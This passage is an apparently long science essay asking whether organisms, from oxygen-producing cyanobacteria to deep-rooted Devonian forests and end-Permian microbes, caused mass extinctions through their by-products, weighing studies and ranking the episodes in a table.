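Some microbes had defences long before there was oxygen in the air. The magazine Eos reported in 2022 that genetic reconstructions suggest microbes already had enzymes to break down hydrogen peroxide 3.5 billion years ago, about a billion years before the Great Oxidation Event. This raises the question of where the peroxide came from.

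Jordan Stone tested one possible source of hydrogen peroxide at Newcastle University. Stone sealed basalt or granite in small glass tubes, replaced the air with nitrogen, crushed the rock, and added oxygen-free water. Hydrogen peroxide formed when the tubes were hotter than 80°C. Earthquakes could have had the same effect in hot, wet rock at mid-ocean ridges or more than about a kilometre underground. The experiment shows that the Earth could produce this poison without photosynthesis, but not that microbes evolved their enzymes in such rock.

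Many anaerobes had probably also been exposed to oxygen itself, in the oases around cyanobacteria. Catling and Zahnle (2020), in *The Archean atmosphere*, estimate that water in these oases held 0.001 to 0.017 millimoles of oxygen per litre, compared with 0.25 in surface seawater today. If the air held 1 to 10 percent of today's oxygen, surface water would hold a similar range, about 0.0025 to 0.025 millimoles per litre. On these figures, some microbes already lived with such oxygen levels, and the Great Oxidation Event mainly spread them across the planet. If oxygen overshot to today's level for a time, the danger was greater, because surface water then held about fifteen times the highest estimate for an oasis.

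The change was also slow compared with the lives of microbes. If oxygen took 300,000 years to level off, as in one simulation by Wogan and colleagues, a microbe that divides once a month would have gone through 3.6 million generations. Oxygen could have risen much faster in a particular bay, but bacteria can also acquire useful genes from one another, so not every lineage had to evolve its own defences.

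Above all, oxygen did not reach everywhere. Most geochemists think the deep sea stayed largely oxygen-free for more than a billion years after the event. Even now, mud a few centimetres below an oxygenated seabed often contains no oxygen. Anaerobes still live in such mud, in swamps, in rock deep underground and in the guts of animals, which evolved long afterwards. A refuge for microbes can also be tiny, since a spoonful of mud holds a very large population.

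Oxygen created new opportunities for anaerobes. Anammox bacteria cannot live with much oxygen, but they depend on it indirectly. They get their energy by combining ammonium with nitrite, and other microbes use oxygen to make most of that nitrite. *Phylogenomic Evidence for the Origin of Obligate Anaerobic Anammox Bacteria Around the Great Oxidation Event* dates their origin to about 2.12 billion years ago, with a likely range of 2.00 to 2.23 billion. Other microbes use nitrate in place of oxygen to break down food. According to *Phylogenetic reconciliation*, a review of methods for tracing the history of genes, the enzymes for this spread widely among microbes after the oxygen rise.

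None of this proves that losses were small. Birds are dinosaurs, but their survival does not mean that few dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. Anaerobic life could easily have survived a disaster that eliminated most anaerobic species.

### What the family tree of bacteria can show

Without fossils, researchers have to reconstruct the history of bacteria from species alive today. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025), in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, did this with 1,007 genomes. They arranged the bacteria in a family tree and compared it with the histories of thousands of individual genes to estimate which genes each ancestor carried. They also trained a machine-learning model to predict from a living bacterium's genes whether it uses oxygen, and applied the model to the ancestors.

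The last step was to date the tree. Davín and colleagues assumed that most oxygen-using branches are no older than the Great Oxidation Event, but allowed strong evidence to override the assumption. They also used fossils of more complex organisms, because the energy-producing parts of those organisms' cells descend from bacteria.

The results suggest that most bacterial phyla, the major divisions of bacteria, began as anaerobes and that many lineages began using oxygen after the event. At least three lineages used it earlier, the first nearly 900 million years before the event. The first was an ancestor of the cyanobacteria, so bacteria may have been able to use traces of oxygen before they could produce it. After oxygen rose, lineages that used it branched faster than anaerobic ones, according to the University of Bristol, where some of the team work.

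The method assumes that most bacteria adapted after the event, so these dates are not independent evidence that they did. The three early cases are more informative because they emerged despite that assumption. They also conflict with *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event and terminated the Lomagundi excursion*, which places the origin of the enzymes for breathing oxygen after the event.

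Other family trees give different dates. Davín's team puts the last common ancestor of all living bacteria between 4.4 and 3.9 billion years ago, while *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* puts it between 4.0 and 3.5 billion. In *Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth's Oxygen Boom*, Khedkar reports that Philip Hugenholtz, one of Davín's co-authors, would like to see the work repeated with more genomes, of which more than 100,000 are available.

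Even a perfect version of this tree could miss a mass extinction, because it includes only lineages with living descendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 phyla existed before the oxygen rise and that oxygen destroyed 60 of them. A tree built from today's genomes would show the remaining 40, but it could look the same if there had been only 40 phyla and none had died out. Losses within a phylum are just as easy to miss. If one species in ten thousand survived in the mud and later diversified, the phylum would still appear, with a branch reaching back before the event.

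Oxygen users branched faster, perhaps because oxygen gave them much more energy from their food or because the deaths of anaerobes left habitats empty. Both could be true.

Much of the ocean's early microbial life might be missing from the evolutionary tree. *A timeline of bacterial and archaeal diversification in the ocean* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Uyeda and Aylward, 2023) found that most of the microbial groups abundant in the ocean today colonized it within the last 800 million years, so other microbes must have lived there during the Great Oxidation Event. Some of their descendants may survive in other habitats, and some groups may have died out, but we cannot distinguish these outcomes using the tree.

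### Bacterial extinction rates

Statistical methods can recover some information about extinct lineages from a tree of living species. They treat the tree as the result of two rates, one at which lineages split and one at which they die out. Lineages that split off recently have had little time to die out, so the tree has a surplus of young branches. The larger the surplus, the higher the estimated extinction rate. *Evolutionary Roots and Diversification of the Genus Aeromonas*, a study of one group of bacteria, explains that researchers resort to such models because bacteria lack a reliable fossil record, many look alike, and their relationships are often complicated.

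In the best-known estimate for bacteria as a whole, published in 2018, Stilianos Louca and colleagues concluded that most bacterial lineages that ever lived are now extinct. According to *Adaptive radiations in natural populations of prokaryotes*, their results show that new lineages appear only slightly faster than existing ones die out. This undermines the idea that microbes are too numerous and widespread to go extinct.

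It also makes an ancient catastrophe harder to detect. Take a thousand lineages and suppose, again only for illustration, that every million years they produce 50 new ones and lose 45. If the rates stay constant, the share of lineages that still have descendants after a very long time is

1 − 45/50 = 0.1.

Even without a catastrophe, nine out of ten lineages alive 2.4 billion years ago would then have no living descendants. If oxygen had killed half of the lineages at once, 5 percent would have descendants today instead of 10 percent. Nobody knows how many lineages existed at the start, so we can't tell whether the survivors are 5 or 10 percent of them.

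The rates are also averages over very long periods, so a brief spike 2.4 billion years ago could go undetected. Some studies find bursts of new lineages in bacterial evolutionary trees, but these bursts don't show how many lineages died out. Many of these studies also use a single slowly changing gene to tell species apart. Two bacteria with nearly identical copies of that gene may differ greatly in other ways, including their tolerance of oxygen, so it is unclear what "a share of species" means for microbes.

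### The collapse came when oxygen fell

Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019), in *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, found that productivity, the rate at which photosynthesis makes organic matter, declined by more than 80 percent, and possibly more than 99 percent. This decline came at the end of the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen probably fell. Some popular accounts misreport these figures as the share of life or of species that oxygen killed.

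The evidence comes from crystals of barite, a sulfate mineral, on the Belcher Islands in Hudson Bay. The oxygen atoms in the sulfate preserve a record of the air in which it formed. Oxygen has three stable isotopes, and reactions involving ozone high in the atmosphere leave ordinary oxygen gas with slightly too little oxygen-17. Photosynthesis adds fresh oxygen that lacks this shortage. When photosynthesis slows, the shortage in the air grows. Hodgskiss and colleagues measure it in much the same way as the departures in sulfur:

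Δ¹⁷O = δ¹⁷O − 0.5305 × δ¹⁸O

The crystals had values between −0.78 and −0.55 parts per thousand, compared with −0.09 for sulfate in today's sea. Only about 8 to 15 percent of the oxygen in sulfate from weathered pyrite comes from the air, so the shortage in the air must have been much larger.

Sulfate samples from earlier in the event average −0.18, and those from the long period after it average −0.68. Barium and sulfur isotopes suggest that the sulfate in the Belcher crystals formed about 2.02 billion years ago and later moved into younger rock, which places the change at the end of the event. The change took at most 39 to 90 million years.

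The size of the decline depends on how much oxygen was in the air, because a larger stock of oxygen takes more photosynthesis to dilute the shortage. If oxygen did not change, productivity must still have fallen more than fivefold. Hodgskiss and colleagues think it more likely that oxygen fell from between 1 and 10 percent of today's level to between 0.1 and 1 percent. In that case, productivity fell about tenfold, from roughly 60 percent of today's rate to 6 percent. If oxygen had started at 10 to 100 percent of today's level, productivity would have fallen nearly 200-fold. It would have had to start at over eleven times today's rate, and Hodgskiss and colleagues doubt that the early ocean could have supported that.

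Their preferred cause is a shortage of nutrients, most likely phosphorus. A nutrient-poor ocean could have made a tenth as much organic matter without losing any particular species, just as a poor field may yield a tenth as much wheat as a fertilised one and still grow wheat. Productivity is also a rate, so it does not directly give the number of organisms alive at one time.

The worst extinction known from animal fossils, about 252 million years ago, eliminated most marine species, yet Hodgskiss and colleagues cite a fall in productivity of only a little over twofold for it. They compare the Belcher decline with such extinctions only in terms of productivity, and note that researchers do not regard the end of the Great Oxidation Event as a major biological event.

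Stanford University's press release *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* encouraged the confusion. It compares the decline in the rate of production with the loss of nearly three-quarters of plant and animal species at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, although these are different measures. It correctly reports that life multiplied after oxygen entered the air and that the die-off came several hundred million years later, when oxygen plummeted.

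This sequence fits poorly with the idea of an oxygen holocaust, because productivity appears to have been higher during the event than after it. In *Nitrogen fixation sustained productivity in the wake of the Palaeoproterozoic Great Oxygenation Event*, Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018) credit nitrogen-fixing microbes with keeping productivity up after the rise. These microbes convert nitrogen gas using an enzyme that oxygen disables. However, cyanobacteria may have accounted for most of the production, so anaerobes could still have fared badly in a productive ocean.

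### Deaths without a count

*Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* distinguishes mass mortality from mass extinction. It describes the evidence for a microbial mass extinction as scant, but considers it reasonable to infer mass mortality because oxygen is toxic to unprotected cells and strict anaerobes. This seems right. The worldwide change in chemistry is certain, and heavy local losses are very plausible, especially in shallow seas where oxygenated water spread over communities that had never been exposed to it. The share of the world's microbial species that died out could have been 1 percent or 90 percent, and no existing method can distinguish between the two.

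The possibility claim requires only that oxygen eliminated one species, not that it caused a mass extinction. With so many anaerobes in sunlit water, it would be surprising if all of them had survived. But that is an inference from chemistry, and nobody can name a species that oxygen wiped out. The event is therefore not a documented case of extinction by waste, and it provides no death rate that could be used in a forecast about humans.

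## Did land plants and later microbes cause mass extinctions?

Land plants may have started one mass extinction, about 372 million years ago in the Late Devonian. The first deep-rooted forests may have sent so much phosphorus into the sea that large parts of it lost their oxygen. Researchers have also blamed organisms for three other crises, but the evidence for those is weaker, and volcanoes are a much better explanation for the largest of them.

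All four crises happened within the last 560 million years, when large organisms were leaving fossils, so palaeontologists can count the groups that disappeared. The causes are harder to establish because most of these crises involved the sea losing oxygen or the climate changing, and organisms and volcanoes can each cause either change.

### The end of the Ediacaran organisms

The Ediacaran organisms were the earliest large, complex forms of life. They lived on the seabed from about 575 to 539 million years ago, and most had soft bodies shaped like fronds, discs or quilted ovals. Many were probably early animals. Their diversity fell sharply about 550 million years ago. Nearly all the remaining kinds disappeared about 539 million years ago, around the start of the Cambrian period, when more familiar kinds of animals were spreading.

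Newer animals may have displaced the Ediacaran organisms. Worm-like animals burrowed through the seabed for food and disturbed the mats of microbes on which many Ediacaran organisms lived. Other new animals filtered food from the water, and some were predators. Only the burrowing would count as by-product harm, because a burrower gains nothing from the death of a neighbour that needed the mat, whereas a predator gains a meal and a filter-feeder gains food that a competitor loses. The main rival explanation is a sudden change in the environment, such as a loss of oxygen.

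*Environmental drivers of the first major animal extinction* (Evans, Tu and colleagues, 2022) compared fossils from around the world from before and after the first decline. Of 70 genera (groups of closely related species) that lived before it, only 14 were found afterwards, a loss of 80 percent. Poor preservation does not seem to explain the loss, because the later rocks come from similar latitudes and shallow-water settings and contain similar types of fossil.

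If burrowers had caused this decline, organisms that stayed in one place and filtered their food should have suffered most. But Evans and colleagues found similar losses among organisms regardless of how they fed or moved. Complex burrowing also appears mainly in rocks younger than the decline. The survivors tended to have a large surface area for their volume, which would have helped them absorb oxygen when it was scarce. The study has no direct evidence of what might have lowered the oxygen.

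In *Causes and consequences of end-Ediacaran extinction*, Darroch, Smith and colleagues (2023) question the argument from body shape. One of the main surviving groups seems to have lived partly buried in sediment, so much of its surface may not have touched the water. A large surface may also have evolved for feeding rather than for taking in oxygen. They attribute the first decline to the newer animals and the second to eruptions where continents were splitting apart, though they call this model highly speculative.

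The evidence from burrows only partly fits their model. *Increase in metazoan ecosystem engineering prior to the Ediacaran–Cambrian boundary* found that burrowing in Namibia increased dramatically before the Cambrian began. The Namibian rocks formed after the first decline, so the increase is more likely to explain the second, which Darroch and colleagues attribute to volcanoes. Some burrows in South China may be closer in age to the first decline. According to *Advent of three-dimensional sediment exploration reveals Ediacaran-Cambrian ecosystem transition*, animals there dug down into the seabed as well as along it. They mixed the sediment but could not have spread oxygen widely through it, which limits how much they could have changed its chemistry.

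In *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition*, Doerrler, Gan and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither a rise nor a fall in oxygen killed the last Ediacaran organisms in the second decline. Where the sea lacks oxygen, sediment takes up uranium-238 slightly more readily than the lighter uranium-235, which leaves a smaller share of uranium-238 in the seawater and in the limestone that forms in it. In Siberian rocks that share stays low before, during and after the decline, which suggests that most of the ocean lacked oxygen throughout. Doerrler and colleagues suggest that the sea level dropped and left shallow habitats dry, too salty or exposed to extreme temperatures. Their results do not bear on the first decline, some 11 million years earlier.

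Changes in ecological communities also count against a sudden catastrophe. *Metacommunity analyses show an increase in ecological specialisation throughout the Ediacaran period* describes communities that became more specialised over time, whereas catastrophes tend to leave generalists. Evans and colleagues think the survivors of the first decline may have been generalists, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

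Even the size of the losses is uncertain. Darroch and colleagues calculate that 74.1 percent of genera disappeared in the first decline and 91 percent in the second. But they warn that the fossils are grouped into periods of about 10 to 15 million years, and that many genera appear in only one period. A genus that died out in the middle of a period would seem to have died out in the crisis at the end of that period.

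New fossils have changed the estimates in both directions. *New Discovery of Younger Ediacaran Biota* (Giles, 2026) describes a site in Newfoundland that is 551 million years old, 13 million years younger than other such sites in the region. Organisms that seemed to have died out much earlier were therefore still alive just before the first decline, which raises its estimated toll to around 80 percent. *Possible dickinsoniomorphs from the latest Ediacaran Nama Group, southern Namibia* (Gibson, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports possible survivors of a group thought to have died out in that decline. These fossils lie directly above volcanic ash about 539 million years old, but they are too poorly preserved to identify with certainty.

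The newer animals more likely worsened the Ediacaran losses than started them. The kinds of organisms lost in the first decline fit a shortage of oxygen better than damage from burrowing, and nobody has linked that shortage to any organism. Burrowers and predators had become more common by the second decline, and could have put pressure on a group that was already much reduced.

### Early plants and the Ordovician ice age

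The Late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago, was the first of the "Big Five", the largest mass extinctions of the last 500 million years. Estimates of the loss range from about 70 to 85 percent of marine species. The extinction came in two pulses, one as an ice age began and the other as it ended.

Plants could have helped bring on the ice by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Rainwater containing carbon dioxide slowly dissolves silicate rocks, and rivers carry the dissolved calcium to the sea, where it ends up in limestone. In simplified form, the overall reaction is:

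CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Plants speed up this weathering by breaking the rock surface and releasing acids. In 2012 Timothy Lenton and colleagues proposed that the first land plants, which resembled mosses and liverworts, did this enough to cool the planet. In the laboratory, they grew moss on rock for about three months and found that the moss-covered rock released more calcium and magnesium than bare rock. Adding the faster weathering to a climate model cooled the simulated Ordovician climate by about 5°C. The moss also released extra phosphorus, which could have fertilised algae in the sea.

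The experiment shows that moss can speed up weathering, but the effect of a moss-covered continent is much less certain. *Constraining the role of early land plants in Palaeozoic weathering* objects that this line of work extrapolated from grains of rock to the whole land surface. It had put the effect of early plants at 25 to 75 percent of that of modern forests. But early plants had no roots, so they could reach only a thin layer of rock. On the paper's figures, they released 0.005 to 0.01 moles of calcium per square metre each year, compared with about 0.2 for trees:

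0.005 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 percent
0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 5 percent

An effect this small would not have started an ice age.

A global simulation gives a much larger effect. *High potential for weathering and climate effects of non-vascular vegetation* estimates that non-vascular plants could have chemically altered 2.8 cubic kilometres of rock a year, about three times the amount that weathers today. The rock record does not preserve the actual amount. In the simulation, weathering also depends strongly on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so plants that removed the gas would have slowed their own weathering and tended to limit the cooling.

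The cooling may have happened without plants. In *Volcanism and basalt weathering drove Ordovician climatic cooling*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated sea temperatures from oxygen isotopes in conodonts, the tooth-like fossils of small marine animals. They found the cooling began about 470 million years ago and lasted roughly 25 million years.

They attribute the cooling to volcanic activity. Sediments from several parts of the cooling period contain excess mercury, which volcanoes release. The ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86 in seawater also fell, from about 0.7090 to 0.7080. Basalt, a common volcanic rock, has a low ratio, so the fall suggests that more basalt was weathering. Over millions of years, the cooling from this weathering could have outweighed the warming from volcanic gases.

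Plants may still have appeared early enough to contribute to the cooling. *Ordovician ash geochemistry and the establishment of land plants* cites liverwort-like spores from about 476 million years ago. If land plants made them, plants appeared about 6 million years before the cooling. But a few spores do not show that plants covered enough ground to affect the climate. Plants and basalt could also have removed carbon dioxide at the same time.

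Organisms may have contributed to the extinction by reducing oxygen in the sea as well as by cooling the climate. Phosphorus from the land can feed algae, and bacteria that decompose the dead algae use up oxygen. For a long time, nobody had a good way to measure phosphorus in the ancient sea. In *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change*, Dodd, Li and colleagues (2026) used the small amount of phosphate trapped in carbonate minerals as they form in seawater. At four sites in Canada, Estonia and South China, phosphate rose from no more than about 0.06 millimoles per mole of carbonate to between 0.12 and 0.18.

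The rise in phosphorus began after the first pulse of extinction and peaked at the start of the second. Dodd and colleagues conclude that phosphorus probably did not cause the first pulse, unless marine life was unusually sensitive to a very small increase. Uranium isotopes also suggest that oxygen loss became widespread only after that pulse. The team thinks the first extinctions came from cooling and a fall in sea level, which drained shallow tropical seas. Phosphorus explains the second pulse much better, because its peak coincided with oxygen loss and extinction.

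The phosphorus could have come from plants or volcanic rock, and the measurements cannot distinguish between these sources. *Rapid marine oxygen fluctuations linked to climate-driven weathering* links changes in oxygen to weathering that sped up and slowed down with the climate, which would not require any new kind of plant. The paper modeled three possible histories of phosphorus supply but did not measure the supply itself.

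Phosphorus also doesn't easily account for the amount of cooling in the model that Dodd and colleagues used. The model produces about 5°C of cooling only in runs where carbon isotopes in seawater shift by up to 18 parts per thousand, while the rocks at their Ordovician sites show shifts of 1 to 5. Dodd and colleagues suggest that the real climate responded more strongly to carbon dioxide than the model does. Alternatively, something other than phosphorus may have caused much of the cooling.

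Early plants may therefore have worsened the Ordovician crisis, but the evidence that they started it is weak. Their effect on weathering could have been tiny or very large, and the weathering of volcanic rock explains the start of the cooling at least as well. Algae probably contributed to the second pulse of extinction, regardless of what supplied their phosphorus.

### Forests and the Late Devonian seas

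By the Late Devonian, some plants had become trees with deep roots. In a 1998 paper, Thomas Algeo and Stephen Scheckler argued that these trees helped cause extinctions in the sea. The roots broke up bedrock and released phosphorus, which rain washed from the new soils into rivers and the sea. The phosphorus fed algae. When the algae died and sank, the bacteria that decomposed them used up the oxygen in the water, and animals suffocated. If this explanation is right, it is a clear example of by-product harm, because the trees gained nothing from those deaths.

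A little phosphorus can remove a lot of oxygen. Marine algae typically contain about 106 carbon atoms for each atom of phosphorus, and their complete decay uses about 138 molecules of oxygen. Surface seawater today holds about 0.25 millimoles of oxygen per litre. The phosphorus needed to grow enough algae to remove it all is

0.25 ÷ 138 ≈ 0.0018 millimoles per litre.

This is only an illustration, because waves and currents replace some of the oxygen. But the process can reinforce itself. Dodd and colleagues explain that seabed mud retains less phosphorus once the water above it has lost its oxygen. The phosphorus returns to the water and feeds more algae. The burial of dead algae also removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the climate.

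Dodd and colleagues cite an estimate that the Late Devonian extinction eliminated about 80 percent of marine species. The worst-hit animals included corals and the stromatoporoids, a group of reef-building sponges. Losses were heaviest on shallow tropical shelves, while many animals in deeper water or nearer the poles fared better. The extinction came in two main pulses, as in the Ordovician.

Ancient lakes offer a way to study phosphorus before it reached the sea. Smart, Filippelli and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced terrestrial nutrient release during the Devonian emergence and expansion of forests*, examined sediments from five lake beds in Scotland and Greenland. Scientific American reported that phosphorus declined gradually from the middle to the late Devonian, with sudden spikes. Smart and colleagues attribute the spikes to trees, including *Archaeopteris*, an early relative of conifers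 that formed some of the first forests. Large amounts of the soil these trees created periodically washed into lakes and seas.

Five lake beds from one region cannot show what was happening on other continents. Computer models can produce widespread oxygen loss from spikes of this size, but only by assuming that other rivers carried similar amounts of phosphorus. The Geological Society of America's *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants* acknowledges that the evidence comes from a limited area and that plants may have been only a contributing cause of the extinctions.

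The main extinction also came at least 11 million years after complex roots first appeared. Those roots date from the middle of the Givetian, a stage that ended about 383 million years ago. The Geological Society of America suggests that different plants colonised different regions at different times, which would have released phosphorus in repeated bursts. This might explain why the Devonian had at least six significant marine extinctions instead of one.

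Repeated bursts could explain almost any extinction date unless researchers can show when forests arrived in each region, and the records of those arrivals are still patchy. *Geochemical Evidence of First Forestation in the Southernmost Euramerica* stresses the need for such regional records and notes that the environmental changes may have caused the spread of plants and soils, rather than the reverse.

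Algeo has since pointed to an earlier example in the Early Devonian, when land plants diversified rapidly, the climate cooled strongly, and oxygen-poor water spread through the sea. This gives some support to the idea that land plants caused the sea to lose oxygen. But none of the Big Five extinctions happened then, so the same process does not always lead to an extinction on that scale.

Dodd and colleagues tested the idea with marine rocks from Western Australia, South China and Nevada. Phosphate in the carbonate rose before and during the first Devonian pulse and peaked near the start of the second. It rose from about 0.05 to 0.09 millimoles per mole in Nevada and from 0.12 to 0.2 in South China. The Australian record is noisier and shows a smaller rise, from 0.1 to 0.12. Uranium isotopes suggest that oxygen loss spread as phosphorus increased, and the phosphorus peak may coincide with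 a peak in the lake sediments.

After the extinction, however, phosphorus peaked again, reaching 0.13 in Nevada and Australia and 0.24 in South China, higher than the first peak at all three sites. Oxygen seems to have fallen again too, but no extinction pulse followed. Perhaps the most vulnerable species had already died out, and the second peak only delayed the recovery of reefs. The second peak shows that a large rise in phosphorus was not enough by itself to cause a mass extinction.

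Volcanoes and asteroid impacts are the main possible non-biological causes. Eruptions could have changed the climate directly and also supplied phosphorus through fresh, fast-weathering rock. *Precisely dating the Frasnian–Famennian boundary* explains that the extinction has been difficult to match with particular eruptions or craters because its date has been uncertain. Dodd and colleagues consider both forests and volcanic rock possible sources of the phosphorus in seawater, so its presence does not show which cause was responsible.

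Some researchers suspected that wildfires made the sea lose oxygen by destroying forests and so releasing nutrients. *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events* found that the fires came after the loss of oxygen, so they cannot have caused it. The sea's loss of oxygen probably led to the fires instead. Burial of dead algae leaves oxygen in the air, as the burial of organic matter did during the Great Oxidation Event, and extra oxygen makes forests burn more easily. If forests did fertilise the sea, the resulting fires may have harmed them.

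Of these four crises, the Late Devonian is the one with the strongest evidence that organisms were the starting cause. Roots could have released phosphorus, and phosphorus in the sea did rise at about the right time. But nobody has shown that trees supplied most of that phosphorus, and volcanic rock could have supplied it instead.

### Volcanoes and microbes at the end of the Permian

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was the worst in the history of animals. Alaska Native News' *Researchers confirm cause of Earth’s biggest mass extinction* (2026) reports losses of 96 percent of marine species and 70 percent of land animals. *Early Triassic Griesbachian microbial mounds in the Upper Yangtze Region, southwest China* estimates losses of over 90 percent of marine species and 70 percent of the genera of land vertebrates. *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018) gives the extinction's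 duration as about 60,000 years.

Most geologists blame the mass extinction about 252 million years ago on enormous eruptions in Siberia, which left lava fields known as the Siberian Traps. Magma also pushed into coal and other carbon-rich sediments and heated them, releasing carbon dioxide and methane. These gases warmed the planet. Warmer water holds less oxygen, but the animals in it need more. Space Daily's *About 252 million years ago, Siberian volcanoes heated Earth's oceans* (2026) reports on a 2026 study that links the pattern of extinctions to this combination of heat and low oxygen.

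*Global nickel anomaly links Siberian Traps eruptions* reports unusually high nickel in rocks from the time of the extinction and traces the nickel to the eruptions. The same rocks show a drop in carbon-13, the heavier stable isotope of carbon, and signs that surface temperatures rose by about 8°C.

In 2014 Daniel Rothman and colleagues proposed that a microbe set off the disaster. *Methanosarcina*, a methanogen, had acquired genes from a bacterium that let it turn acetate, a common product of decay, into methane very efficiently:

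CH₃COO⁻ + H⁺ → CH₄ + CO₂

Rothman's team argued that carbon had built up in the sea at an accelerating rate, as it might if a microbe with a new source of food were multiplying. They estimated that the pathway for using this food evolved at about the time of the extinction. Methane-producing microbes need nickel for their enzymes, and the eruptions supplied it. The methane would have warmed the planet and reacted with oxygen to produce more carbon dioxide.

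The drop in carbon-13 makes microbial methane an attractive explanation because methane needs relatively little carbon to produce it. Suppose, with round numbers, that the sea and air hold 100 units of carbon with an average isotope value of 0 parts per thousand, and that adding M units with value d lowers the average to −5. Then

M × d = (100 + M) × (−5).

Methane from microbes has a value of around −60, so 9 units are enough. Coal and other buried organic matter have a value of around −25, so 25 units are needed. Carbon dioxide from deep in the Earth has a value of about −5, so no amount of it could lower the average that far. Volcanoes could still have caused the drop if their magma heated enough coal. The actual drop of 5 to 7 parts per thousand is therefore consistent with either microbial methane or coal heated by magma.

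The date of the new pathway is also too uncertain to link it to the extinction. *Acetate Metabolism in Anaerobes from the Domain Archaea* reports a proposed origin between 250 and 300 million years ago. That range is more than 800 times as long as the extinction. *Potential Role of Acetyl-CoA Synthetase (acs) and Malate Dehydrogenase (mae)* argues from the structure and evolution of related enzymes that microbes could have released large amounts of methane long before the extinction. On that view, a change in the environment must have triggered the release.

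The eruptions are the obvious candidate for that change. Even in Rothman's account, volcanoes supplied the nickel that the microbes needed. In that account, the microbes would have made a volcanic disaster worse. The eruptions could also have released methane without the microbes.

Other microbes probably did some of the killing. When oxygen runs out, certain bacteria use sulfate in its place to break down organic matter:

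SO₄²⁻ + 2CH₂O → H₂S + 2HCO₃⁻

The hydrogen sulfide these bacteria release is poisonous to most animals. *The Silurian Hypothesis* cites evidence of sulfide-rich water across much of the end-Permian ocean. Lee Kump and colleagues suggested in 2005 that the gas also escaped into the air and harmed life on land. The palaeontologist Peter Ward later used this extinction to support the Medea hypothesis, the idea that life tends to make its planet less habitable. But the bacteria had existed for a very long time and became so dangerous only when the sea lost its oxygen.

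Microbes also slowed the recovery in some places. Mays, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Lethal microbial blooms delayed freshwater ecosystem recovery following the end-Permian extinction*, studied rocks from the Sydney Basin in Australia. After the forests there collapsed, algae and bacteria multiplied in lakes and other low-lying waters, with algae as concentrated as in modern harmful blooms. The blooms began before any plants had started to return. Repeated blooms delayed the recovery of freshwater life for hundreds of thousands of years.

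The microbial mounds paper describes a similar expansion in the sea, where microbes built deposits more than 10 metres thick above the extinction layer, perhaps partly because fewer animals were left to graze on them or burrow through them. The paper estimates that recovery took about 5 million years overall, but the pace varied from place to place. Guo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid riparian ecosystem recovery in low-latitudinal North China*, found that riverside ecosystems in North China had re-established within about 2 million years.

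Microbes worsened the end-Permian crisis and made it last longer, but volcanoes almost certainly started it.

### Comparing organisms with volcanoes

Volcanic causes are easier to test. Eruptions release mercury and nickel, so geologists can look for evidence of an eruption separately from the damage it may have done. Phosphorus that roots freed from bedrock is identical to phosphorus that rain dissolved out of fresh lava, so researchers have to rely on timing and location to tell where it came from. An extinction caused by plants would therefore be hard to prove even if it had happened.

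Volcanoes also better explain the speed of some extinctions. The end-Permian losses took tens of thousands of years, while forests spread over millions. But a slow cause can have a sudden effect. In the Great Oxidation Event, for example, oxygen may have risen suddenly after the reactions that removed it had slowly weakened. The release of phosphorus from oxygen-poor mud might give the sea a similar tipping point, so the slow spread of trees does not rule them out as a cause.

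In several of these crises, organisms and volcanoes may have acted together. Eruptions can supply nutrients and heat that help algae grow. Bacteria then use up the oxygen, and other bacteria produce sulfide. The possibility claim does not require replicators to expand without help, so an algal bloom that suffocates a reef is a fair example whether the phosphorus came from roots or lava. It is a less pure example of harm from waste than hydrogen sulfide, because the bacteria that decompose the algae also consume oxygen that animals need.

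The second Ordovician pulse and the Devonian reef losses therefore support the possibility claim better than the idea that plants started either crisis. They lend little support to the likelihood claim, because algae and sulfide-producing bacteria have lived in the sea throughout the history of animals and their growth has only rarely coincided with a mass extinction. The phosphorus peak after the Devonian extinction is an example of such growth without another mass extinction.

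The table ranks each episode, with 1 as the strongest, on biological cause (how well the evidence shows that organisms started the environmental change) and on extinction evidence (how well fossils document the loss). The Ordovician ranks just above the Ediacaran for biological cause because experiments confirm that moss speeds up weathering, while the pattern of Ediacaran victims is evidence against burrowers as the cause. The Great Oxidation Event has the clearest biological cause but no count of lost species. The end-Permian extinction has the best fossil evidence of loss but the weakest evidence of a biological cause.

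| Episode | Suspected organisms | Most likely role of organisms | Estimated loss | Rank for biological cause | Rank for extinction evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oxidation Event, from about 2.4 billion years ago | Cyanobacteria | Supplied the oxygen; its effect on species is unknown | Unknown | 1 | 5 |
| Late Devonian, about 372 million years ago | Deep-rooted trees, algae | May have started the crisis | About 80% of marine species | 2 | 2 (tied) |
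| Late Ordovician, about 445 million years ago | Moss-like plants, algae | Probably worsened the second pulse | 70–85% of marine species | 3 | 2 (tied) |
| End of the Ediacaran organisms, about 550 and 539 million years ago | Burrowing, filter-feeding and predatory animals | May have worsened the losses | 74–80% of genera, then 91% | 4 | 4 |
| End-Permian, about 252 million years ago | Methane- and sulfide-producing microbes | Worsened a volcanic crisis and slowed recovery | Over 90% of marine species | 5 | 1 |

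## Can organisms be seen wiping out others through their by-products today?

In the laboratory, bacterial waste can wipe out whole populations within days, including those of other species. In open water, algal blooms kill fish by the tonne but rarely eliminate a species. Humans have eliminated hundreds of species, mostly unintentionally, by taking over habitat and introducing foreign predators. Pollution has usually been one cause among several.

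These cases differ in what the harmful party gains. In *by-product harm*, it gains nothing from the damage, as when a factory's waste poisons a river. In *habitat conversion*, it gains the land or water that others live in. A farmer who drains a marsh gains a field, and would lose nothing if the marsh's frogs survived elsewhere. In *direct killing*, it kills its victims on purpose, for food, for sale or to get rid of them, though hunters seldom want to wipe out the whole species.

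### Bacteria that kill themselves

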